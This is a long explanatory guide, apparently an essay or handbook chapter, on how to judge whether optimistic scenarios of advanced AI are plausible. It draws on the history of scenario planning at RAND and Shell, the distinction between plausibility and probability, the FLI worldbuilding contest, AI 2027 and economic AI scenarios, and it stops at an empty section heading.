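# How to judge whether a positive scenario of advanced AI is plausible

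## What a scenario is and what "plausible" means

A scenario describes one possible course of future events, usually as a story with causes and dates. Research groups, companies and individual writers now publish many scenarios about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In a positive scenario, advanced AI arrives and the outcome is good by the author's stated standard. Authors mostly claim that events could plausibly go this way, not that they will, and it is harder than it seems to say exactly what that claim means.

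In one short example of a scenario, a few companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, around 2030. Alignment succeeds, meaning the systems' goals and behaviour match what people intend. By 2036 anyone with a phone can consult, for free, an AI doctor as good as the best human specialists. (Longer scenarios often go on to superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task.) The author calls the scenario plausible. That could mean it is likely, somebody could make it happen, or merely that nobody can refute it. A health ministry deciding how many doctors to train would want to know which meaning the author intends.

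The most useful definition of a "plausible" scenario is one that is believable enough, given present knowledge, to deserve serious consideration. This is a stronger standard than "not refuted" and a weaker one than "likely", and it has no fixed probability attached. The definition is a choice, since the field has no official one. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, observes that scholars present plausibility as a necessary but not sufficient test of a scenario, yet have no consensus on what it means or how to apply it.

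### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning began with US military planners after the Second World War. New weapons took years to develop, and planners could not know what the world would be like by then or what the Soviet Union would build in response. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US military, wrote stories about how wars might start and escalate. The name "scenario" came from Hollywood. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) repeats an account in which the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the old film term because "screenplay" did not sound dignified enough. Kahn liked it because it emphasised storytelling more than forecasting.

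A similar practice developed in France around the same time, led by Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel. According to Wilkinson and Kupers's *Living in the Futures* (2013), the Americans came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, while the French concentrated on what ought to happen. Ted Newland and Pierre Wack, who shaped the method at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell from the late 1960s on, knew both traditions but wanted neither approach. They wanted scenarios to be plausible above all. Shell also generally avoided naming a favourite, because when planners offer one good future and one bad one, Wilkinson and Kupers write, "there is nothing to learn in heaven". Anyone who writes a positive scenario of AI needs an answer to that objection.

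Shell had reason to distrust probabilistic forecasts. In January 1971 its planners produced a probabilistic study of oil costs. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) recalls that the study apparently did not allow for oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, had himself guessed $10 to $12 for the later 1970s, and the price rise that followed the war of October 1973 was about what he had expected. The episode is at best partial support for using scenarios instead of probabilities. Dropping the probabilities led the planners to consider higher prices, but Jefferson reports that even in "Energy Crisis", the most alarming story in their January 1973 scenario book, oil reached only $6.15.

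Planners were already testing hopeful stories in the same period. In September 1972 Wack's team showed Shell's top managers a scenario in which the world found plenty of oil and little had to change, roughly as many of them expected. The team called it the "three-miracles" scenario, and Wack (1985) explains in *Scenarios* what it required. Exploration had to succeed everywhere at once. Shell's own staff gave each oil province about a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed, and only a very small chance that all of them would. The producing countries had to pump as fast as consumers wanted and bank the surplus money, even though inflation would erode its value. And because there would be no spare capacity, there could be no wars in the region, no accidents and no unexpected peaks in demand. After seeing these requirements, the managers found it hard to keep believing in the scenario.

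The team at Shell wrote out what that future depended on but didn't prove it impossible. The 30% in the middle of the argument is a probability, and Wack also describes a rival family of scenarios, the ones with an oil shock, as the most likely outcome. So the company that made "plausible, not probable" famous did think about likelihood, though it declined to put numbers on whole scenarios.

### The objection to probabilities

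Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, give the reason for declining to assign probabilities to scenarios: probabilities assume an exhaustive list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody has such a list over a long horizon, because some of what could happen hasn't been thought of yet.

The AI doctor example shows how the difficulty arises. Suppose a forecaster sees three possibilities for medical AI in 2036: it is free to all (10%), available only to those who pay (60%), or forbidden by regulators (30%). The probabilities must add up to 100%. A colleague then points out a fourth possibility, in which people have AI systems that monitor their health continuously and no longer visit doctors, human or artificial. If the forecaster gives this 20%, the other three must fall by a total of 20 points, although nobody has learned anything that counts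 against them. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle thought this absurd. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* describes this as the problem of "additivity" and presents Shackle's alternative, which was to measure disbelief. A person asks how surprised they would be if an outcome occurred, supposing that they still saw the world as they do today. The answer can range from not at all surprised to utterly astonished. These degrees of surprise need not add up to a fixed total, so a new possibility can be added without changing the ratings of the others.

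Shackle also worried about what he called crucial decisions, those that change the circumstances in which people make them. Such decisions can't be repeated under the same conditions, so we can't estimate the odds of their outcomes by counting, as a gambler can with coin tosses. Shell could not cut its refining capacity over and over to see how often the cut helped, and the first arrival of AGI can't be repeated either.

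The obvious reply to this objection is to keep a line on the list for "something else". A forecaster who had reserved 20% for the unforeseen could take the fourth outcome's probability from that reserve and leave the other numbers unchanged. Derbyshire reports that Shackle rejected this device as a mere admission that the list is incomplete. An honest forecaster might be glad to admit that, but the reply provides no evidence about how large the reserve should be.

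The objection applies only when someone divides 100% among a set of rival scenarios, which its defenders tend not to mention. A single scenario either happens or it doesn't, and those two outcomes cover every possible future. So it always makes formal sense to ask how probable the free-doctor story is. Whether the resulting number has any basis is a separate question that remains in dispute.

Derbyshire, drawing on Jefferson's recollections, also gives a more practical reason why Shell's planners didn't assign probabilities to scenarios. Once a scenario had a number, people discussed the number and lost interest in working through unlikely futures, including those that could have done the company great damage. This reason holds up better than the point about lists because it is about how people behave in meetings, which fixing the mathematics wouldn't change.

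### Five words to keep apart

A scenario is possible if it contains no contradiction and breaks no law of nature. The free AI doctor is clearly possible, but a doctor that never makes a mistake, even when patients leave out the symptom that matters, is not, because it would lack the information it needs. Possibility is a very weak test. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Wack at first let his team consider any scenario they couldn't show by logic to be implausible, but later dropped the rule because it let in too many.

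The story is plausible if, on what people now know, it is believable enough to be worth serious attention. A decent way to test this is to ask Shackle's question, which here is whether a well-informed person would be astonished to wake up in 2036 and find the free doctor there. They probably wouldn't be, though they might be a little surprised that it cost nothing. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy* (Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, 2017) calls for scenarios that are "neither too improbable nor too familiar". The condition about familiarity has more to do with usefulness than with belief, since a dull forecast can be perfectly believable. The condition about improbability shows that the book needs some rough idea of likelihood to explain what it means by plausible, even though it refuses to assign probabilities to scenarios.

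In everyday speech, "probable" means more likely than not. In the strict sense, a probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how likely an event is, and the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Someone can, without contradiction, find the free-doctor story entirely believable and give it a probability of 0.05, because it requires AGI on schedule, successful alignment, permissive regulators in nearly every country and somebody to pay for the computing. If twenty mutually exclusive stories about medicine in 2036 cover everything that could happen, and each has a probability of 0.05, then one of them will come true even though each is improbable. A reader who rejected every improbable scenario would therefore reject the one that actually happens.

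A scenario is feasible if identifiable actors could bring it about, given their means, limits and motives. The health ministry of a rich country might well have the money and voter support to give its citizens a free AI doctor. No organisation has the money, authority and motive to do that for everyone on Earth, but it could still happen piecemeal, for example if prices fall and companies give the service away to win customers. So a scenario can be plausible even if no single actor could carry it out as a plan. A scenario can also be feasible but improbable, for example if the ministry has the means and some reason to provide the AI doctor but will probably spend the money on hospitals instead.

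Finally, desirable means good by some stated standard, and it is independent of the other four terms. If the excellent AI doctor in the 2036 example were expensive, and everyone else used a free one funded by advertising medicines to the people it examines, many readers would find the scenario more probable than the original, but very few would want it. Even the original is not desirable to everyone, since some specialists might lose income, so a positive scenario needs to state the standard by which it counts as positive.

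### How "plausible" and "probable" got tangled

According to Merriam-Webster's *Word of the Day* (2008), "plausible" comes from the Latin for "worthy of applause" and can still mean "seemingly fair, reasonable, or valuable but often not so". The fullest account of how plausibility relates to probability is Ramírez and Selin's *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (2014), which surveys the history of both terms in English and in scenario planning.

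*The Aesthetics of Story-telling as a Technology of the Plausible*, by Eidinow and Ramirez, traces the history of plausibility and its relation to probability. In 1558 "plausibility" could mean a disposition to approve. Near the end of the seventeenth century, the philosopher John Locke helped establish probability as a kind of inference for cases where experience gives too little evidence. In the eighteenth century, mathematicians learned to calculate probability and it became central to statistics, while plausibility still meant the appearance of being credible. The work of Thomas Bayes then blurred the distinction again, because on the Bayesian view a probability can express a person's degree of belief, and plausibility had always concerned belief.

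Scenario planners inherited the muddle. Ramírez and Selin found that scholars who argued for one of the two concepts often overlooked the strengths of the other. Derbyshire, who draws on their paper, lists the quarrels that lie behind the choice: numbers against words, people who hope to get close to prediction against people who think prediction hopeless, scenario work as a science against scenario work as an art. Where a scholar stands on these tends to settle which word the scholar prefers. There is not even agreement on which concept contains which. The French planner Michel Godet treats the possible as part of the probable, and others have it the other way round. (On the meanings given above Godet has to be wrong, since anything with a probability above zero is possible.)

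Ramírez and Selin argue that the field should stop treating plausibility and probability as rivals and look for ways to combine them. They describe their paper as conceptual and exploratory and its findings as tentative, so it offers no evidence that mixed methods lead to better decisions. Their argument is still persuasive, mostly because the two concepts address different questions. Someone can first ask whether a story is coherent and believable enough to think about, and then ask how likely it is. Wack's team more or less did this with the three miracles, when they used a 30% estimate in an argument about plausibility.

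Eight years before Ramírez and Selin, van der Helm (2006) complained in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* that people who study the future often use "probable", "possible" and "plausible" as if they meant the same thing. He argued that a careful distinction would also give them a clearer idea of what their work is for. His view is broadly compatible with Ramírez and Selin's, because people can only combine two judgements sensibly if they first tell them apart.

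Ordinary readers don't seem to distinguish "plausible" from "probable". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment that imitated one stage of a standard scenario exercise. Participants thought about the coronavirus pandemic or the United Kingdom housing market and named extreme high and low values for outcomes such as the number of deaths. The researchers asked some participants for extremes that were still "probable", others for extremes that were still "plausible", and others for "surprising" ones. The answers for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, and a follow-up analysis showed that participants understood the two words in much the same way. Participants asked for "surprising" values gave more extreme answers than the other two groups.

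These people were estimating quantities, and someone reading a twenty-page story about AGI may understand "plausible" differently. Still, this is the best direct evidence available, and it is awkward for anyone who publishes scenarios. Many readers will take "plausible" to mean "this will probably happen", even when the author is making no claim about likelihood.

### Plausible to whom, and when

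Since plausibility depends on present knowledge, it also depends on whose knowledge that is. Eidinow and Ramirez describe plausibility as something people build in conversation, and they compare the process to debugging software. One person tells a story, another asks how a certain step could happen, the first revises it, and a third person raises new objections to the improved version. On this account, a scenario that has survived hostile readers has a stronger claim to be called plausible than a first draft, however well the draft is written.

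The process does not always end in agreement. In October 1974 Shell's planners issued two long-term scenarios, and one of them, "A New Belle Epoque", was a positive scenario, though it wasn't called one. Jefferson recalls that Wack and Newland took it seriously, while most of the group saw few or no grounds for such optimism. They all worked on one small team and had the same material. An author who calls a scenario plausible without saying who found it so therefore leaves out important information.

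Judgements of plausibility can also go stale because, as the paper on the 2025 experiment notes, people judge largely by fit with what has happened before. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from NASA's Johnson Space Center. In the mid-2000s a planning team there wrote scenarios that gave a large place to private spaceflight. Many of the centre's leaders, who knew more about human spaceflight than almost anyone, thought it unrealistic that companies would carry people into space. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. In 2020 the private company SpaceX flew two NASA astronauts to the space station.

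Experience has even less time to catch up with AI. As of December 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much of what an attentive reader knew about their limits a year ago is out of date. Someone who asks Shackle's question about the free-doctor story with the AI of 2024 in mind will be too surprised by the doctor. But the story also depends on regulators, budgets and phone networks in poor countries, and a reader overly impressed by how fast the software improves could just as easily not be surprised enough by those parts.

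## Establish what the scenario claims

People who argue about whether a scenario is plausible often disagree about what it claims. One reader may take a story about 2045 as a forecast and another as a plan, when the author may have meant neither. The first step is therefore to sort the scenario's statements into predictions, recommendations and illustrations, because different evidence counts against each.

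### Predictions, recommendations and illustrations

Scholars usually sort whole scenarios by the question each one answers. *The field of scenarios*, by Goeminne and Mutombo, lists three kinds: predictive scenarios cover what will happen, exploratory scenarios cover what can happen, and prescriptive scenarios, which scholars tend to call "normative", cover how somebody can reach a specific target. Most stories about AI can move from forecast to advice within a paragraph, so it is better to sort them sentence by sentence.

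The story of the free AI doctor can include a prediction, a recommendation and an illustration. "By 2036 anyone with a phone will be able to consult an excellent AI doctor for free" is a prediction. If there is good evidence that nobody will pay for the computing, it is probably wrong. "Rich countries should pay for a free AI doctor" is a recommendation. It might have a 5% chance of happening and still be good advice, since the author knows that governments aren't doing it and is asking them to start. "A fisherman in Mombasa photographs a rash at six in the morning and has a prescription before his boat leaves" is an illustration. Nobody claims that this fisherman will exist, so the sentence fails only if it contradicts the rest of the story or shows something that couldn't happen.

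A recommendation can still be wrong on the facts, because it assumes that somebody could carry it out and that the good outcome would follow if they did. The second assumption is a conditional prediction, which a reader can test like any other prediction. Low odds of success also matter when a half-finished attempt would be worse than none. For example, if a country closed its medical schools to prepare for a free AI doctor that never came, it would be worse off than if it had ignored the advice.

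Illustrations cause the most confusion, because they can look like forecasts. In *A year-by-year timeline to 2045*, the blogger dw2 (2022) puts 9.2% of the world's people in full democracies in 2027, 35.7% in 2032 and 100.0% in 2041. Deaths from violence fall from 590,000 in 2022 to 59 in 2045. dw2 wrote the timeline for a contest that required a number for every year, so the decimals reflect the contest's rules more than any precise expectation about democracy. Judged as a forecast, the timeline was soon wrong, since the G7 group of rich countries did not become a "D16" of leading democracies in 2023. It is fairer to ask whether the events could lead to one another in the way the timeline suggests.

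### The worldbuilding contest

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, opened the worldbuilding contest in January 2022 and offered up to $100,000 for "plausible, aspirational" futures that included AGI. Worldbuilding means inventing a setting in enough detail for stories to take place in it, as novelists and film studios do. According to the Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams entered, with 352 people from 44 countries. The Millennium Project, whose team was among the fourth-place winners, puts the number of registrations at about 500, so most who signed up never finished.

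Every entry had to accept the same ground rules:

- The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing fast, and AI is changing the world one sector at a time.
- The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising.
- There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes.
- The world is not a dystopia, and the future looks bright.

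Entrants wrote a timeline with two events and one number for each year from 2022, two short stories about a day in 2045, and answers to a set of questions. They also made a picture, video or piece of music. One question asked, for an answer of less than 250 words, how their world had kept AGI safe and under control. Nearly everything else in an entry depended on that answer.

Judges in the Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest were to pick 20 finalists, according to its organisers in *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI’s Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). The public would then have a month to comment on the finalists, and the judges would use those comments in ranking them. First prize was $20,000, the two second prizes were $10,000 each, and the smallest prizes were $1,000. Larger teams got more, with a team of five receiving double. Jones (2022) announced the winners on 1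 July in the *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*.

First prize went to "To Light" by Mako Yass. *Imagine A World* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about the winning entries, describes the story's world as one in which dove-shaped drones hand out a pill that cures most diseases, people can upload their minds, and everyone owns an almost equal share of all resources. The good outcome depends on the story's critical assumption, that people can devise tests that reveal what an AI system really intends before anyone releases it. The drones and the pill are illustrations.

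Seven researchers, most of them at Cambridge, shared second place in the contest for a scenario in which a central AGI system runs the world. Another episode of *Imagine A World* presents it under the name "Core Central". The main computer sits under Antarctica, and a new United Nations agency checks that it takes account of values from around the world. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary from the team's home institution, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, says that a vast increase in funding for alignment research from the late 2020s onwards mattered more than the agency. That claim is the most useful one in the summary for testing the scenario, because people can soon check whether funding has risen.

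In the other second-place world, "Peace Through Prophecy", government improves before AI does. Wagner's summary of his team's entry, in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, describes governments that make wiser decisions by using new forms of voting and prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of policies. The reforms spread because countries compete for faster growth, and the wiser governments then agree on a joint plan for aligning superintelligence. The critical assumption is political, so an expert on machine learning would be the wrong person to judge it.

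### Were the rules themselves plausible?

Some commenters on the Future of Life Institute's post *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* thought that no entry could succeed. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and a complete transformation of the world at about the same time, which would mean that no story could both follow the contest's rules and be plausible. Another, Czynski, argued that AGI would change every sector at once, and that even slow self-improvement by AI systems would upset the balance between the great powers.

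One reply used arithmetic to defend the rule about timing. Suppose AI speeds up growth gradually, so that the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. An eight-year doubling means average growth of about 9% a year, roughly twice the rate at the time. If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, four years remain before the two-year doubling starts, and that doubling takes two more. Someone who uses "AGI" for the AI that exists at the 9% point therefore has at least six years before extreme growth begins, and the rules required only five. Czynski answered that growth like this would still cause great disruption in world politics. That seems right. The arithmetic shows how a scenario could satisfy the rule about timing, but it doesn't address the rule about the balance of power.

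One of the organisers pointed out that Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave about a 20% chance at the time that a takeoff would last more than sixty months. That is high enough for the assumption to deserve serious thought, but the forecast covers only one of the rules.

The organisers' main reply was that the whole task was to find a believable route to a fixed end. They added a note to their post saying the rules were meant to make entrants work out how the world might avoid wars and upsets of power as AGI arrives. In the podcast, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute acknowledged a tension between such a powerful technology and such a familiar world, and said that resolving it was part of the entrants' job. On this reading, the rules set a target, and it can be a reasonable one even if people will probably miss it.

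This defence works well for the rules about peace and dystopia, which describe things people can work for, but less well for the pace of technological change, which may depend on facts about AI that nobody chooses. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had published his own scenario the year before, made this point in the same discussion. He expected entrants to reach their happy endings by quietly setting the background facts to "easy mode", for example by making alignment simple or takeoff slow, and he was worried about this rather than about the stories being too hopeful. He compared it to an imagined contest in January 2020 for optimistic stories about Covid. Entrants would have written about a virus that spread less easily and vaccines that worked better, and a government that planned around those stories might have ordered lockdowns harsh enough to do damage but too mild to stop the real virus.

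Kokotajlo's remedy was to start from realistic background facts and let the characters do difficult things. Readers can aim to do what the characters do, even if it is very hard, but they can't choose to face a less infectious virus. An entry could even make the slow pace a choice, for example by having people ask an aligned AGI to release new technology gradually. The Future of Life Institute agreed that stories are more interesting when things go well through agency rather than luck, and said it would consider changing the rules to emphasise this.

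After becoming a finalist, Wagner returned to the discussion and admitted that his story made the adoption of new institutions look "effortless and inevitable", when he thought it was a long shot. He was surprised by how gloomy many entries were about companies and the climate, but thought many contestants didn't realise how hard alignment was. This is one contestant's impression of what entrants did, though the admission about his own entry is more credible because it went against his interest.

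The Protopian Prize, a fiction contest launched in 2026, asks for achievable futures that come about through incremental progress rather than revolutionary leaps. The organisers set this pace of change in advance, so an entry that meets the brief is not evidence that progress will be incremental.

### A forecast and a set of what-ifs

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of a fictional company that builds superhuman AI. They call the scenario their best guess, not a recommendation, and say their goal is "predictive accuracy", so the right test is to compare it with events. For example, they expected the AI agents of mid-2025 to be impressive in theory but unreliable, with the best performance costing hundreds of dollars a month, and readers can check whether that was so.

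Even a stated forecast needs careful reading. In November 2025 the group added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and no other year more than 10%. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster still thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive that year. If 2027 passed without AGI, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

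*AI 2027* also has two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story period by period without trying to reach a particular ending, and arrived at the one they call "race". They then added a "slowdown" branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful way things could end, from roughly the same premises. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. Still, only the first ending came from asking what would happen next. The hopeful one began with a destination, which makes it closer to a contest entry, and a reader shouldn't give it the authority of the forecast it branches from. (The group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, announces in its title that it is a plan.)

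*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios for the American economy up to 2030. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The economists write that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". They choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it improves each task and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. A model then calculates growth, wages and unemployment from those choices. In the "modest" scenario, total output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the "substantial" scenario and 32% higher in the "extreme" one, where nearly one in five workers in office, sales, professional and management jobs is unemployed and workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

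The paper claims that certain results would follow from its assumptions, not that those assumptions will come true. It would therefore be a mistake to object that AI won't do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, as the extreme scenario assumes. A reader can instead challenge the link between the assumptions and the results. For example, the model assumes that one kind of task is a poor substitute for another, so cheap legal research helps less if court hearings stay slow. Korinek and colleagues set their measure of substitutability at 0.5 and acknowledge that published estimates run from below one to above one. Scholars disagree about how to classify such "what if" studies. FoAM's *scenario methods* summarises a typology by Lena Börjeson and colleagues that files them under prediction, which is partly right because they predict what would follow from a supposition.

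The economists give no probabilities for their scenarios, but readers may still supply their own. The economists also surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the median answers produced results close to the substantial scenario, which is the middle one. The survey only measures what the public expects, so it doesn't show that this scenario is likely. The model also leaves out catastrophic risks, politics and financial crises, so the 32% isn't evidence that very rapid progress in AI would turn out well.

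### The rule against wished-for scenarios

Professional scenario writers have a rule against much of what the contest asked for. Jamais Cascio, writing for the Institute for the Future, says one of the biggest rules drilled into beginners is to avoid scenarios that end in a predetermined, usually preferred, future. A story in which everything goes as desired is rarely useful for analysis, because scenarios are meant to show people what their choices might lead to. Planners at Shell made much the same complaint about utopian scenarios.

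Cascio broke the rule himself in 2015, in a project called Crossroads. He and a group of specialists wrote five scenarios of 2045, all of which had to end with the threat of nuclear war gone. In one, an accidental explosion in Kashmir shocks the world into disarmament. In another, decades of dull diplomacy eventually succeed. In a third, countries drop nuclear weapons because they have found better ones, including tungsten rods that fall from orbit and asteroids they can steer. Each story is followed by an analysis of which innovations would make it more or less likely. Cascio justifies breaking the rule by arguing that people tend to treat the end of the nuclear threat as wishful thinking, and that several believable routes can make it look like a policy choice.

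The case is persuasive, although the main evidence is Cascio's own experience, including his report that the diplomatic story provoked the nuclear specialists. The exercise seems to have worked because he kept judging the routes after fixing the endpoint. Six years later, he said the least plausible scenario was one in which new climate institutions take on disarmament, and he blamed his own habit of being too optimistic about global cooperation. Several of the contest's winning worlds also rely on global cooperation.

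Crossroads also showed that one description of an ending can cover different outcomes. A world that has replaced nuclear weapons with steerable asteroids has achieved nuclear disarmament, but not the kind most disarmament campaigners want. The contest's phrase "not a dystopia" was similarly broad. "Hall of Mirrors", a third-place winner, met that description with a world where, according to the Future of Life Institute, AI improves medicine but splits society into media bubbles that cannot agree on anything, and most people can't tell a human stranger from an artificial one.

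A wished-for scenario can also be worth writing for a single idea it produces. Aguirre recalls that a similar exercise in 2019 produced the idea of AI assistants with a legal duty to act in their user's interest, as doctors and lawyers must, and that two published papers came out of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a broader claim for fiction, noting that novelists explored cyberspace and the attention economy before either existed. These successes are weak evidence without a count of the misses. But a reader can judge the idea of a loyal assistant separately, even if the rest of the scenario isn't believable.

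### Questions to ask before testing

- Who wrote it, and what do they gain if people believe it? The chief executive of an AI company wrote the hopeful essay "Machines of Loving Grace", and contest entrants were competing for money. Neither fact makes a claim false, but both suggest where to look for convenient assumptions.
- For whom did they write it? The Future of Life Institute wanted ideas for policy and also better publicity, and a story can serve one purpose without serving the other. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how organisations describe the future of AI, adds a useful question about who wins and who loses in the future on offer.
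- Which parts did the author fix in advance? If the good ending was one of them, the fact that the story ends well is no evidence of anything. Where the author fixed a background fact, such as a slow takeoff, find out whether anyone could bring it about.
- What would count as the scenario failing? For a prediction, it might be a date that passes without the event. For a recommendation, it might be proof that nobody could carry it out, or that it wouldn't work if they did. If the author can't name anything, the document is probably an illustration.
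- Which assumptions are critical? Delete one and see whether the good outcome still follows. "To Light" survives without its dove-shaped drones, but not without its tests of what AI systems intend.

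## Choose the criteria

Once readers have picked out a scenario's critical assumptions, they need criteria for judging them, and scholars have proposed quite a few. Some criteria require evidence that the events could occur. Others come from research into why people believe stories, which is a different question. Checking whether anything similar has happened before works worst for AI, though it is the test most people try first.

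### "It can happen"

Scenario planners usually check several qualities. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026), a study of two possible futures for programming, uses a typical list: a scenario should be plausible, free of contradictions, useful for making decisions, new enough to challenge conventional wisdom, and different in kind from the way people work now. The researchers tested their two scenarios against this list by interviewing leading software engineers.

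Most of these requirements are demanding, but the one for plausibility is only that the scenario "may possibly happen". *Polyscene* (2026), a paper that treats scenario writing as a planning problem, similarly defines a scenario as plausible if it can happen. The researchers add that plausibility doesn't rank scenarios, so they regard all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible.

Shell leaves out probabilities because managers might pick one scenario and ignore the rest, and the reason for not ranking scenarios is much the same. This approach works if the team has already thrown out its bad ideas. But for a single published scenario, "it can happen" is no stronger a test than mere possibility, which almost any scenario passes.

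Most people who read AI scenarios are choosing among stories that somebody else wrote. *Designing solutions for uncertain futures* distinguishes people who make scenarios from people who adapt existing ones, and offers a quality checklist for choosing an existing set. Unlike the makers, who remember why they believed each step, readers must find the evidence in the text or look for it elsewhere.

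### Enough evidence that it could occur

Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, ask for more. They call a scenario sufficiently plausible if it holds enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable", that is, able to occur. To make this usable they propose a graded set of "plausibility indications", which are kinds of evidence that a reader can look for:

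- It has happened before.
- It is happening somewhere else now.
- Somebody has built a working prototype.
- Theory supports it.

Suppose that in a scenario, the people of Phoenix, Arizona, drink their own purified waste water by 2050. Windhoek, the capital of Namibia, has added purified waste water to its drinking supply since 1968, so the claim has both a precedent and a current example. If no city had tried it, a pilot plant supplying one office block would still be some evidence. If there were no pilot plant either, the author would have to rely on what chemists know about filtering water, and a reader should want stronger evidence before planning a city around it.

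Phoenix was the test case. Keeler's doctoral thesis, *Quenching Our Thirst for Future Knowledge* (2014), which includes the same study, appraises each projection in a set of scenarios for the city in 2050, and then one complete scenario, "Phoenix Overwhelmed". Appraising each projection separately is sensible because many of them have already happened somewhere, even though no city has experienced a whole scenario for 2050.

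Keeler hoped the indications would help establish the legitimacy of "radically different or transformative scenarios", although a test like this might be expected to favour the status quo. Somebody who proposes a big change can answer the objection that it is unrealistic by naming a place where it has already happened. People who write positive AI scenarios could use the indications in the same way, though they will find fewer examples.

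Wiek and colleagues also distinguish plausibility from probability and consistency, which people confuse with it. Windhoek shows that a city can use purified waste water for drinking, but not how many cities will. Consistency is about whether the parts of a scenario fit together. One projection might have Phoenix fill up with detached houses and green lawns, and another might have it halve its water use. Each could have a good precedent, but they would still be hard to combine, so checking each projection separately isn't enough.

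The third is desirability. There can be excellent evidence for an undesirable future, which "Phoenix Overwhelmed" appears to be, judging by its name. In later work on Phoenix's water in 2030, Keeler used a different tool for each question: a survey to find out what local water officials preferred, a matrix to check consistency, and a simulation to work out the effects on the water system.

Desirability is sometimes still used as evidence of plausibility. *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* asked its interviewees whether they wanted the scenarios to happen, because they might bring them about and their wishes could indicate how hard they would push. That's reasonable, but the evidence is the motive of people who are able to act, so it belongs under feasibility. The wishes of the author, or of readers in general, count for very little.

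The approach's obvious weakness is that "enough evidence" has no threshold. I think most users would find it a worse problem that the result depends largely on how they describe the event. Almost any event has a precedent if it is described loosely ("a new technology transformed medicine"), but none does if it is described exactly ("an AI system cured pancreatic cancer in 2034").

The evidence may also come from a world unlike the one in the scenario. Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, uses "plausibility squared" for judgements about what is plausible inside an imagined world that is itself only more or less plausible as a successor to ours. Most stories about AGI need this kind of judgement. A reader has to decide whether AGI could arrive by 2030, and then what hospitals could do in a world that has it. Even if a precedent from 1995 is good evidence about hospitals in general, it may be poor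 evidence about hospitals with AGI.

### Why people believe a story

Psychologists have studied how people judge plausibility. Connell (2004) gives the example of a bottle that rolls off a shelf. If it breaks on the floor, people find the story plausible because they know that fragile things break when they fall on hard surfaces. If it melts, they find the story less plausible because they can't connect the two events. *A model of plausibility* (2006) describes a computer model of this process, which uses commonsense knowledge to calculate how well the events in a story fit together.

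The kind of connection between events matters too. In one of two experiments in *What plausibly affects plausibility*, participants rated the plausibility of pairs of sentences describing events. Their ratings depended on whether one event caused the other or merely came before it.

This suggests that each step in a scenario should have a stated cause. But a stated cause can be false. If the writer adds that the shelf stood over a furnace in a glassworks, the melting bottle makes sense, but the reader now has to believe in the furnace as well. The experiments measure what people find believable, and a scenario author can exploit that by stating many causes, even false ones.

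*The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) combines this research with scenario planning, drawing on philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics. These fields are relevant because a scenario resembles an untested hypothesis and is also a story. Philosophers of science have long argued about which untested hypotheses deserve a researcher's time, and readers will overlook many problems in a story if each event seems to follow from the last.

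Schmidt-Scheele took key hypotheses from these fields and tested them in an experiment on how people who use scenarios assess them, analysing the results both statistically and qualitatively. She ends with a conceptual map of indicators of plausibility, which also explains how people's assessments vary with the method used to build the scenario. That last point matters most for readers of AI scenarios. *AI 2027* is a narrative with characters, while the economists at the Anthropic Institute produced a model with inputs and outputs. If the method affects how believable a future seems, some of the difference in how a reader reacts to the two comes from the method rather than the claims about AI.

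A simple precaution is to rewrite the story as a bare list of dated claims and see which ones still convince. It is also worth writing a model's results as a story, because a result that looks solid in a table may become hard to believe once somebody has to describe the people who would make it happen. Neither exercise shows which format gives the right answer, and an experiment on readers can only show what sways them.

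### Agreement between judges

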